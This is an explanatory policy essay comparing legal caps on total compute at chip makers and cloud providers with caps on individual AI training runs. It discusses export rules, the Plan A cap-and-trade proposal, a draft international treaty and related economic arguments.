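# Compute caps at chip and cloud suppliers versus caps on individual training runs

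## What each kind of cap limits, and whom it binds

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The companies that train AI models, known as developers, have used more compute for their leading models almost every year, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Some people who want AI to advance more slowly, or to stop short of a certain level, have therefore proposed legal limits on compute. These limits could apply to the companies that make chips or rent out computing time, capping the total amount of compute, or to each training run (the computation that produces or substantially improves one model), capping its size.

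The usual case for regulating compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can copy data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI, but chips are physical objects, so a government can deny someone access to them. Large clusters of chips also draw enough electricity for outsiders to detect them, their output can be counted, and very few companies make the chips.

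### From chip designer to training run

A single chip passes through several hands before it trains anything, and a regulator could set a limit at each handover.

The AI chip supply chain starts with a designer, most often Nvidia, though AMD and Google also design AI chips. The designer sends its plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent and TSMC's share of advanced chip fabrication at about 90 per cent. A regulator could cap the number of chips made at the foundry.

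At the next stage, the regulator could cap the number of chips sold. This cap might not cover every chip made, because a designer that also runs data centres, as Google does, can keep chips for its own use.

A third option is to cap the computing capacity that chip buyers install in data centres. A fourth is to cap the hours rented from cloud providers, companies that rent out computing time. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This is an option because cloud providers already meter chip-hours, energy and sometimes operations for billing. Like a cap on sales, a cap on hours rented leaves a gap, since it doesn't cover developers that use only their own data centres. Finally, the regulator could cap the FLOP used in a training run, in which a developer sets thousands of chips to work together on one model.

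In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the compute that a training run uses to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, then corresponds to the car's speed, so a cap on chips limits speed while a cap on a run limits distance. Chip caps also differ in what they limit. A cap of one million new chips a year limits growth, but the stock could still reach five million after five years, less whatever wears out. A cap on installed capacity limits the stock itself. Either cap would loosen over time if the regulator simply counted chips, because newer chips are faster. A workable cap would need a unit such as the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

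### Supplier caps and run caps

A *supplier cap* limits the total compute that chip makers may produce or sell, or that cloud providers may install or rent out. A *run cap* limits the compute that any single training run may use.

A supplier cap limits total compute but not what it is used for. The chips might train a new model or do inference, which means running a finished model for customers or inside the developer's own company. They might also do medical research or climate modelling, which Curl and Rozenshtein give as examples of work that chip restrictions affect as much as dangerous work. A run cap limits the compute used in a single training run, but not the number of runs or the amount of inference, so it leaves total compute uncapped. Pistillo and colleagues point out that inference is the largest use of compute for models deployed at scale.

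Someone can break either cap without breaking the other. Suppose a country lets suppliers install no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and limits each training run to 10^26 FLOP. Assume each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a round figure chosen for the example.

In the first case suppliers install exactly 100,000 chips, and one developer rents them all for 100 days. The run comes to

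100,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds × 100 days ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The supplier stays within its cap, but the developer exceeds the run cap on day 29 and finishes at three and a half times that limit.

In the second case, suppliers install 200,000 chips, twice the legal limit, and ten developers use 20,000 each for the same 100 days. Each run takes about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the run cap, so all ten developers comply with the law even though the country has done twice as much training as in the first case.

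A tight enough supplier cap also roughly limits the size of training runs. If suppliers could install only 5,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy all of them for about nineteen months, so a separate run cap would add little. A run cap, however low, does not limit total compute, because developers can always do more runs.

### Thresholds, taxes and customer checks

Several existing or proposed laws include FLOP figures, most of which are thresholds that trigger duties, although commentators sometimes describe the laws as compute limits. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may still train the model, and may later train another with a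 hundred times as much compute under the same duties.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set reporting thresholds for both training runs and hardware. Developers had to report to the government when a training run exceeded 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. Neither threshold limited how much compute anyone could use, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Pistillo and colleagues, who favour thresholds, want regulators to use them as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny. A filter is much more modest than a cap and easier to defend, because a harmless model above the threshold only means paperwork for its developer, whereas a cap would prevent anyone from training it.

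A tax on compute is closer to a cap, but it fixes the price of an extra unit and lets buyers decide how much to use, while a cap fixes the amount and lets the price adjust. Economists who work on pollution often treat the two as near substitutes. Mansur (2012), in *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, notes that a regulator can either levy a carbon tax or issue permits (tradable rights to emit a stated amount) so that their expected price equals the tax. But if demand for compute turns out higher than the regulator expected, a tax lets total use exceed the intended amount, while a cap raises the price instead. Someone who wants a cap because they fear the consequences of exceeding a certain amount of compute will be more worried about the excess use.

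Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require cloud providers to verify who rents their chips. The first Trump administration ordered such checks in 2021, Biden's order extended them to AI, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule on foreign customers who train large models. Curl and Rozenshtein described the requirement as "in flux" in March 2026. A regulator would need this kind of information to enforce almost any cap, but a verified customer could still rent as many chips as it could pay for.

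### What is in force in December 2026

Neither kind of cap appears to be in force in December 2026. A search for one turns up licences, thresholds and bills.

The closest candidate is a US export rule that took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence for advanced AI chips bound for certain data centres anywhere in the world. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of chip speed, to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips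 Abroad* (2026). At the rate assumed in the example above, 750 chips running for a year would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just short of the EU's threshold for a single model.

This rule resembles a supplier cap because it sets a number and places a duty on suppliers, and it may well reduce how much compute Chinese developers can rent. But the number is the point at which a company needs permission, which BIS can grant, and compute for American customers does not count towards it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds data centres together only if they are "linked", meaning that they share computing resources or workloads. On that wording, two unlinked sites could each provide 11 million units without a licence. The rule governs who gets the chips, while Nvidia, TSMC and their customers still determine how many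 exist.

The other export measures of the past two years also leave a seller's worldwide total uncapped. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. A licence for one destination, whatever its conditions, does not limit how much the seller supplies worldwide. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule formally rescinded it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

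Run caps have made less progress. In March 2026 Curl and Rozenshtein classed even the licensing of large training runs as "speculative". Since then, the Ban Superintelligence Act has emerged in the US Congress with some momentum, promoted by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would need credentials from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before working on "advanced" AI, and that the department's head would define "advanced" and could change the definition. If the department defined it in FLOP per run and then refused every application, the effect would be a run cap.

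The bill has not become law, however. Democrats won both houses in November's midterm elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged on 1 December that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear. Voters have already approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These measures could slow construction where they apply, but they do not cap total compute, and companies can build elsewhere.

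### The point of regulation

Climate policymakers have already had a version of this argument. Burning a barrel of oil releases nearly all its carbon into the air, so a government can count the same tonne of carbon when a refinery sells the fuel or when a vehicle emits it. Economists call the place in the supply chain where the legal duty falls the point of regulation.

Mansur follows American petrol through six links: the oil well, the tanker or pipeline, the refinery, the wholesale terminal, the filling station and the car. Cars emit most of the carbon dioxide, but there are more than 244 million vehicles and only about 150 refineries, which is a strong practical reason to count at the refinery. He also warns that "upstream" and "downstream" name no fixed link. In the oil debate, "upstream" usually means refineries. In electricity, it can mean the power plants, which are the polluters,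 with the retailers downstream. The terms are also ambiguous for AI cloud providers, which are downstream of Nvidia and upstream of the developers who rent from them. "Supplier cap" and "run cap" are clearer because they name what the regulator counts.

Let *q* be a firm's output, *F* the carbon in the fuel for each unit of output, and *r* the fraction of that carbon that escapes into the air. The fuel seller's count is *F* × *q* and the smokestack count is *F* × *r* × *q*, so the two carbon counts agree only when *r* is 1. If a power plant captures some of its carbon, *r* falls, which lowers the smokestack count but not the fuel seller's.

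Compute has no such neat match. A year's large training runs use only part of the FLOP that the chips could perform, because the chips also run inference, small experiments and work unrelated to AI, and sometimes sit idle. A run cap also doesn't limit the total FLOP across runs. It resembles a rule that limits how much each power plant may emit but not the number of plants, whereas a carbon cap at the smokestack still limits total tonnes. The two kinds of compute cap therefore differ both in where the duty falls and in what quantity the law limits, and the carbon literature mainly covers the first difference.

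In AI as well, what a cap limits doesn't determine whom it binds. Sastry and colleagues list, among other mechanisms, a compute cap enforced through physical limits on how chips connect to one another. This would restrain the size of a run, but the chip maker would have to build it in. Curl and Rozenshtein describe licensing proposals that would require cloud providers to get government approval before allowing a very large training run. Conversely, a government could limit total compute through developers, by giving them tradable permits for all the compute they use.

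The November export rule changes the point of regulation. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the new rule puts duties both on the companies that sell the hardware and on those that later possess it, including data centre operators. BIS (2026) justified the change by saying that companies could otherwise get around the limits on shipping chips by renting the same chips in a third country. Regulators who start with one part of the supply chain may end up regulating other parts, even if they did not plan to.

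The choice between a supplier cap and a run cap depends on three questions. The first is how many companies a regulator would have to watch, and whether it could measure what it needs to. Both caps would stop some harmless and valuable work, so the second question is which would stop less of it for the same reduction in risk. The third is whether either cap would give developers a reason to spend more on safety. This is not obvious, because neither cap, as defined here, is looser for a developer whose models are safe.

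## The case for capping compute at chip and cloud suppliers

Supporters of a supplier cap doubt that a regulator can learn much about danger from the size of any one training run, because a developer can use compute in many other ways. They would rather limit total compute at the point in the supply chain with the fewest companies to watch.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute can be governed because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply is concentrated. The governance they have in mind is often much milder than a cap, but each of these properties also supports a cap on total compute in a specific way.

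Caps should start with chip makers because only a few companies design or manufacture AI chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports supplier caps, names Huawei as a designer and Intel and SMIC as manufacturers, in addition to Nvidia and TSMC. If governments control what leaves the factories, they can control how fast the world's stock of AI chips grows without knowing what any buyer does with the chips.

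Economists call a good "excludable" if a seller can withhold it. Chips are excludable, so a permit requirement is enforceable. A factory can refuse to ship to a buyer who lacks a permit.

Quantifiability makes trading possible. If the government states permits in H100-equivalents, each one stands for the same amount of computing power whoever holds it.

Detectability matters most for chips that a count at the factory would miss because they already exist or have been smuggled. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators can trace many of the rest through sales records. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the course of AI, estimates that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The group is promoting a plan that depends on this estimate.

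### How Plan A would cap and trade compute

The fullest current proposal for a supplier cap is in *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and most people call Plan A. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

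Under the deal, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would all register with their government and accept inspections, as Alexander explains in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Customers would need permission to resell the chips.

The cap takes effect once AI and robots have begun to speed up the economy. The countries in the deal agree to limit production of both compute and robots. Each government enforces the limit on its own companies, without a world regulator, and the other governments can check that it does.

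Governments then auction permits and use the proceeds to pay their citizens a dividend, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. In any cap-and-trade system, a company with more permits than it needs can sell them to a company with too few. The government sets the total, and the auction and later trades determine which companies get the chips.

Accounts of the plan differ on how fast the cap may rise. Rodriguez and Cox write that nations would cap growth at one doubling per year, but the plan's text limits robot and compute production to fourfold growth a year. The fourfold figure applies to compute. The doubling seems to describe the economy, since Rodriguez and Cox also write that the economy would roughly double every year under the plan. Over five years, fourfold annual growth would multiply production by 1,024, compared with 32 for annual doubling.

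In the story, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. At the rate assumed in the earlier example, 5 billion chips could in principle do 10^26 FLOP of training in 50 seconds. The cap still binds because demand has grown even faster, and a permit for a single robot costs about $200,000. Whether the 5 billion refers to one year's production or the whole stock makes little difference, because when production quadruples every year, about three-quarters of all chips ever made are less than a year old.

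According to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, all American adults would share most of the permit fees, starting at $45,000 each in 2032. These figures are roughly consistent. Eighty million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, and paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion. But $16 trillion is around half of US economic output in 2025, so the payments depend on the explosive growth assumed in the story.

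Plan A limits the models themselves through a separate ceiling on AI capabilities, which inspectors enforce inside the data centres, so the compute cap is less central to its safety case than it might seem. The cap on compute and robots mainly restrains the economic boom that follows, partly so that neither superpower outgrows the other. In Alexander's example, if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, America would pull ahead by a factor of nine after ten years. The figure of 5 billion H100-equivalents should therefore not be taken as an estimate of how much compute is safe, and a stock that grows so fast creates its own dangers if the deal collapses.

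The governments would also have to agree on how to divide the cap. Shares based on existing data centres would favour the United States, and shares based on population would favour China, which has about four times as many people. The AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier US attempt at worldwide licensing, did not need China's consent.

### Phones and laptops

If AI chips become scarce, people will look for compute elsewhere, including in the world's billions of phones and laptops. Plan A does not regulate these devices at first. Alexander points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so laptops don't contain them. Linking many small chips works badly because they have little memory and data moves between them slowly. The largest successful "decentralised" training run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips in separate places, not consumer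 devices. By the plan's estimate, training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

The plan treats consumer chips as a future risk. If production looked likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips or have manufacturers redesign them so that they cannot train AI. They could also do both, requiring permits for ordinary chips and setting no limit on redesigned ones. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s if current growth rates continue. He says buyers would never need a licence, though they might pay a tax for a while.

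Some critics said these rules amounted to a surveillance state. Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register, inspectors visit, and people who don't make or sell the drugs barely notice. He thinks the rules would move chip making from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance and raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent.

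This is a good answer on registration and inspection, but a weaker one on the cap itself. Alexander's example of a cheap controlled drug is Xanax, at $14 for a month's supply, but the US government sets no production quota for Xanax. It does set one for Adderall, which is therefore a closer match for capped chips, and a long Adderall shortage began in the US in 2022. Alexander also mentions "occasional crippling shortages" of controlled drugs. The purpose of a supplier cap is to create scarcity, so if chip prices rose by only a few per cent, the cap probably wouldn't be limiting anyone.

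### What a run cap would miss

Developers learn to train better models by running experiments, most of them small. If a law limited each training run to 10^26 FLOP but left total compute alone, a developer with the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could still run about 350 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each in 100 days. Each experiment would use a hundredth of the legal limit, and the lessons would make the model from the developer's next legal run more capable.

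A finished model can also do more with extra compute by working on a problem longer or attempting it many times and keeping the best answer.

The larger worry is a model that can do AI research. After one training run to make it, the developer can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running the most capable models at once. Few of these agents would work on AI research, but far fewer than 33 million people do that work. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and he told Rodriguez that "the speed of AI progress depends heavily on how much compute there is".

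Experiments, long answers and extra copies of a model all need chips, so a cap on total compute limits all three. The regulator doesn't have to guess which will matter most. This is probably the best argument for a supplier cap, and it gets stronger if AI progress comes to depend less on single large training runs.

However, a total cap does not stop a developer from moving chips from customer service to research. A company that uses 80 per cent of its compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research could double its research compute by reassigning a quarter of the chips that serve customers. Kokotajlo recommends, as one of several smaller steps, a legal limit on such shifts, such as a requirement to keep the 80/20 split. Someone would then have to check how each company uses its chips, which is the kind of checking a supplier cap was meant to avoid.

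Developers can also do more with the same chips each year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, also at Epoch AI, find that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Alexander estimates that the price of chips for the same computing power has fallen only 30 per cent a year. Most of the saving must therefore come from elsewhere, presumably from better methods and more efficient models. Even if the number of chips stopped growing, developers could run more copies of an equally capable model over time.

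### Tighter and cruder caps

One supporter of supplier caps, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, suggests going much further than Plan A by making compute the main lever and heavily restricting its supply, while letting research on algorithms continue. The commenter thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

Another commenter proposes destroying a large share of existing chips, along with the factories and the lithography machines, and expects that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. The commenter argues that officials can find and count machines, but would have a much harder time deciding whether a foreign company's new training method had made its model more dangerous, and then persuading a busy president to confront that country about it.

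A defender of Plan A concedes that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but argues that it could make a secret project more dangerous. A project with 100,000 hidden chips would matter little in Plan A's world of billions of chips, but could have a serious advantage in a world with almost none. The commenter answers that chips wear out after about five years, that a secret project would struggle to replace them, and that spies would probably find it. Neither claims to have settled the question, but it is a difficulty for any strict cap, because each hidden chip matters more when there are fewer legal ones.

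A ban on new data centres is the crudest supplier cap. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, and voters in parts of the United States have since approved dozens of local restrictions. A moratorium is appealing because it is simple. It needs no permits or auctions, and very large building sites are hard to hide.

But a moratorium limits buildings, which are a poor measure of compute. An operator can legally replace old chips with new ones, and if the new chips do three times as many operations for the same electricity, the compute in that building triples. Chip makers could also keep selling to data centres abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could charge more for their existing capacity, because new competitors would have nowhere to build.

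### The charge of bluntness

Curl and Rozenshtein mainly object that rules this far up the supply chain are blunt, because they hold back medical research along with dangerous work.

Supporters can reply that a permit market makes a cap less harmful. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and a permit adds another $40,000. A university laboratory that wants 50 chips pays an extra $2 million, while a developer that wants 100,000 pays an extra $4 billion and may well drop its least useful experiments. But permits go to whoever will pay most, and leading AI developers can pay a great deal, so a laboratory on a fixed grant might be the one that gives up. Chips would go to the most profitable uses, and there is no reason to expect those to be the safest.

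Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, are more hopeful about small users. They base their case for cap-and-trade on access and energy use, not catastrophic risk. They say the race to build ever larger models has pushed academics and smaller companies aside, and that a market that rewarded efficiency would help them. That efficiency is a concern for anyone who wants a cap for safety, because a developer that learns to do more with each chip can train more capable models under the same cap.

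Exemptions are a more direct remedy. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from compute rules, and Plan A initially takes the same approach to phones and laptops. A government could also reserve permits for hospitals and universities, but it would then have to make sure the chips stayed there.

A supplier cap is blunt partly by design. Its supporters doubt that anyone can tell in advance which uses of compute will be dangerous, so they would rather limit all of them. If regulators could reliably identify the dangerous uses, there would be little reason to restrict others, such as climate modeling.

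### Who gets the money

Another objection is that a permit that makes chips more expensive works like a tax on capital, the goods that businesses use to produce other things. Economists usually dislike such taxes because businesses respond by investing less, which can leave workers with worse equipment and lower pay. A supporter of the cap can accept much of this, because the cap is meant to reduce investment in compute.

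Who benefits from the higher price depends on how the government imposes the cap. Suppose a cap allows a million new chips a year, each chip costs $40,000 to supply, and buyers are willing to pay $100,000. Economists call the extra $60,000 per chip, or $60 billion a year, a scarcity rent. Taxing this rent would not reduce the number of chips further, because the cap has already fixed that number. If the government auctions the permits, the public gets the $60 billion. If it gives them to the largest buyers, those buyers get the money. If it orders Nvidia and TSMC to produce less, they can raise their prices and keep the money, much as a cartel would.

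Auctions therefore look like the fairest choice, but they give governments a stake in the size of the market. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing highly autonomous AI systems to harvesting a growing resource. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. Governments would face a similar choice over permit revenue, and Plan A would give voters a stake in that choice. Alexander, whose figures differ from Webull's, describes a dividend pegged to compute that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Voters would have a strong reason to support a looser cap because more compute would raise their income.

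Permits might also miss most of the profit from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an automated economy in which income from capital comes from returns on robots, which competition holds down, and from fees that foreign companies charge for the use of their AI. The lasting surplus in the model comes from those fees, and taxes on robots, compute or tokens largely fail to capture it.

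The United States is home to many of the leading AI companies, so this matters less there than in countries that rent their AI from abroad. Plan A would partly help those countries. It would make companies publish their algorithms, which should leave them less to charge for, and it includes a promise to share the wealth with other members of the deal. Without such terms, a supplier cap could leave a country paying more for AI while most of the profits still went overseas.

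## The case for capping individual training runs

Supporters of a run cap think the dangerous step in AI development is training a new and more capable model. They would limit large training runs but not the supply of chips, so everyone could keep using existing models on as many chips as they can afford.

Supporters of caps on training runs want to act at the training stage because acting later is much harder. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, are also easy to move. Those of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. To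 stop anyone from training a dangerous model, governments mostly have to watch large data centres, but once such a model existed, they would have to watch every small cluster of chips that could run it.

### A draft treaty

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He and his colleagues there have written the most detailed proposal for a run cap, a treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt until researchers learn how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Barnett and his colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify this, though they accept that governments are not yet willing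 to sign.

Member governments would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff and use only training methods on an approved list. The staff could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

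A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using these models, but the limit could make it hard to improve them much.

The limits are far below what developers now use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the developer with 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they would rather ban some harmless runs than allow a catastrophic one. The head of the technical staff could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United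 States and China both approved it. The staff could also exempt work such as medical AI and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. The treaty is a good match for a run cap and has the same main weakness, which is that it limited the size of each test but not the number of tests.

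### Finding and watching the chips

To enforce the ban, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be at a site that its government had declared and opened to inspection. Sixteen H100s working efficiently would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a smaller, undeclared cluster would struggle to break the ban.

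Owners would keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. The 50-chip university laboratory from the previous section would therefore pay no permit fee under this treaty, but it would have inspectors.

Those inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun a sample of the work an operator declared. They could also exploit the fact that, with current methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. Chips joined by slow cables can therefore run models for customers but are of little use for large-scale training.

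If inspectors still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The promise to leave ordinary AI use alone therefore depends on technology for checking chip use, which Scher and colleagues admit is at an early stage.

### A looser cap with a speed limit

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would allow much larger runs but also limit how fast an AI system can run. His proposal, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, starts with a limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty. He would also limit any AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second, which would take 250,000 chips at the rate assumed in the earlier example.

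The speed limit partly addresses the objection that a run cap does not account for what a finished model can do with more chips. Aguirre applies the limit to a whole system of connected models and software, so a developer could not evade it by making a million copies of a model work together. But the developer could presumably run several unconnected systems, each at the limit, and the proposal does not restrict how many.

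Aguirre's caps are higher partly because he intends them only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that unless they were quite low, they probably wouldn't stop AI that could cause serious disruption. To address that risk, he relies on licensing and on making developers legally liable for harm, with the heaviest liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once.

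### Why a run cap still involves chip makers

All three proposals need help from the companies that a supplier cap would bind. Scher and colleagues propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and inspectors would also monitor the makers of the high-speed memory these chips need. Barnett also proposes tracking production, and would encourage small customers to rent computing time instead of buying chips, so that most chips stay in a few large data centres.

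Aguirre would put some of the enforcement inside the chip. A manufacturer could build into each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also make each chip stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed its licence. Aguirre says checking compliance would need only "a handful of large companies" to cooperate.

A government with a run cap would therefore register and inspect many of the same factories and data centres as a government with a supplier cap. Unlike a supplier cap, though, the draft treaty would normally let a member country's chip maker sell as many tracked chips as other members wanted to buy, and no one would need to bid for a permit.

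### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

Training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, trace the change to o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that was trained to reason before answering and did better when it had longer to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI later judged that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

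Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise thresholds that trigger legal duties, such as the 10^26 FLOP line in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Their objection also applies to caps, but less strongly to low ones. DeepSeek-R1, which uses the same kind of reasoning as o1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft treaty would have banned it. Scher and colleagues also count reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used to teach models to reason, toward the limit. The objection applies much more strongly to Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP.

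Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can at least estimate beforehand how much compute the training run will use.

Supporters of training-run caps have a weaker answer to the risks from inference, since a safe model might become dangerous if it thinks for longer or runs as thousands of copies. Barnett replies that this might take so many chips that inspectors would already be watching them. But the inspectors would then need to know what the model was working on, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder than telling whether someone is training a new model.

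They avoid this problem in their treaty by assuming that existing models can't do much to advance AI research. They made that assumption in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. If it is no longer true when governments sign, the dangerous training run will already have happened, and a cap on future runs won't be enough.

### Better methods under the same cap

As training methods improve, a run cap allows more capable models, as does a supplier cap. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one from today's run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years. At the sixtyfold rate, this would take less than fourteen months.

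The draft treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban research into training methods designed to escape monitoring, such as spreading a run across many small sites. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but don't think a cap could last without it. They expect it to be enforceable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some laboratories.

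Supporters of a supplier cap worry about what developers could learn from small experiments. These rules would limit that too, since any experiment above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and could use only methods on the list.

This is a serious drawback for a policy whose appeal is that it leaves most people alone. It might also fail if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, since interviewing human researchers would no longer reveal much. Lowering the cap every year is the obvious alternative, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

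### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose supervising large developers as companies, whatever the size of their training runs. In their example, the rules apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Legislators would not have to revise this figure as often as a FLOP threshold, because companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do.

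A regulator that looked only at models would also miss some important dangers. A developer might let spies steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's own processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, what a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory does not usually make it more dangerous.

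Someone who wants a cap on training runs can agree with nearly all of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a way to decide which companies to regulate and deliberately leave open what those companies should have to do. A government could supervise large developers and also limit their training runs.

The disagreement is more about what regulation is for. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want it to help governments and the public find out how dangerous advanced AI is. People who think the next large run could be catastrophic don't want to find out by letting a company do the run, even under good supervision.

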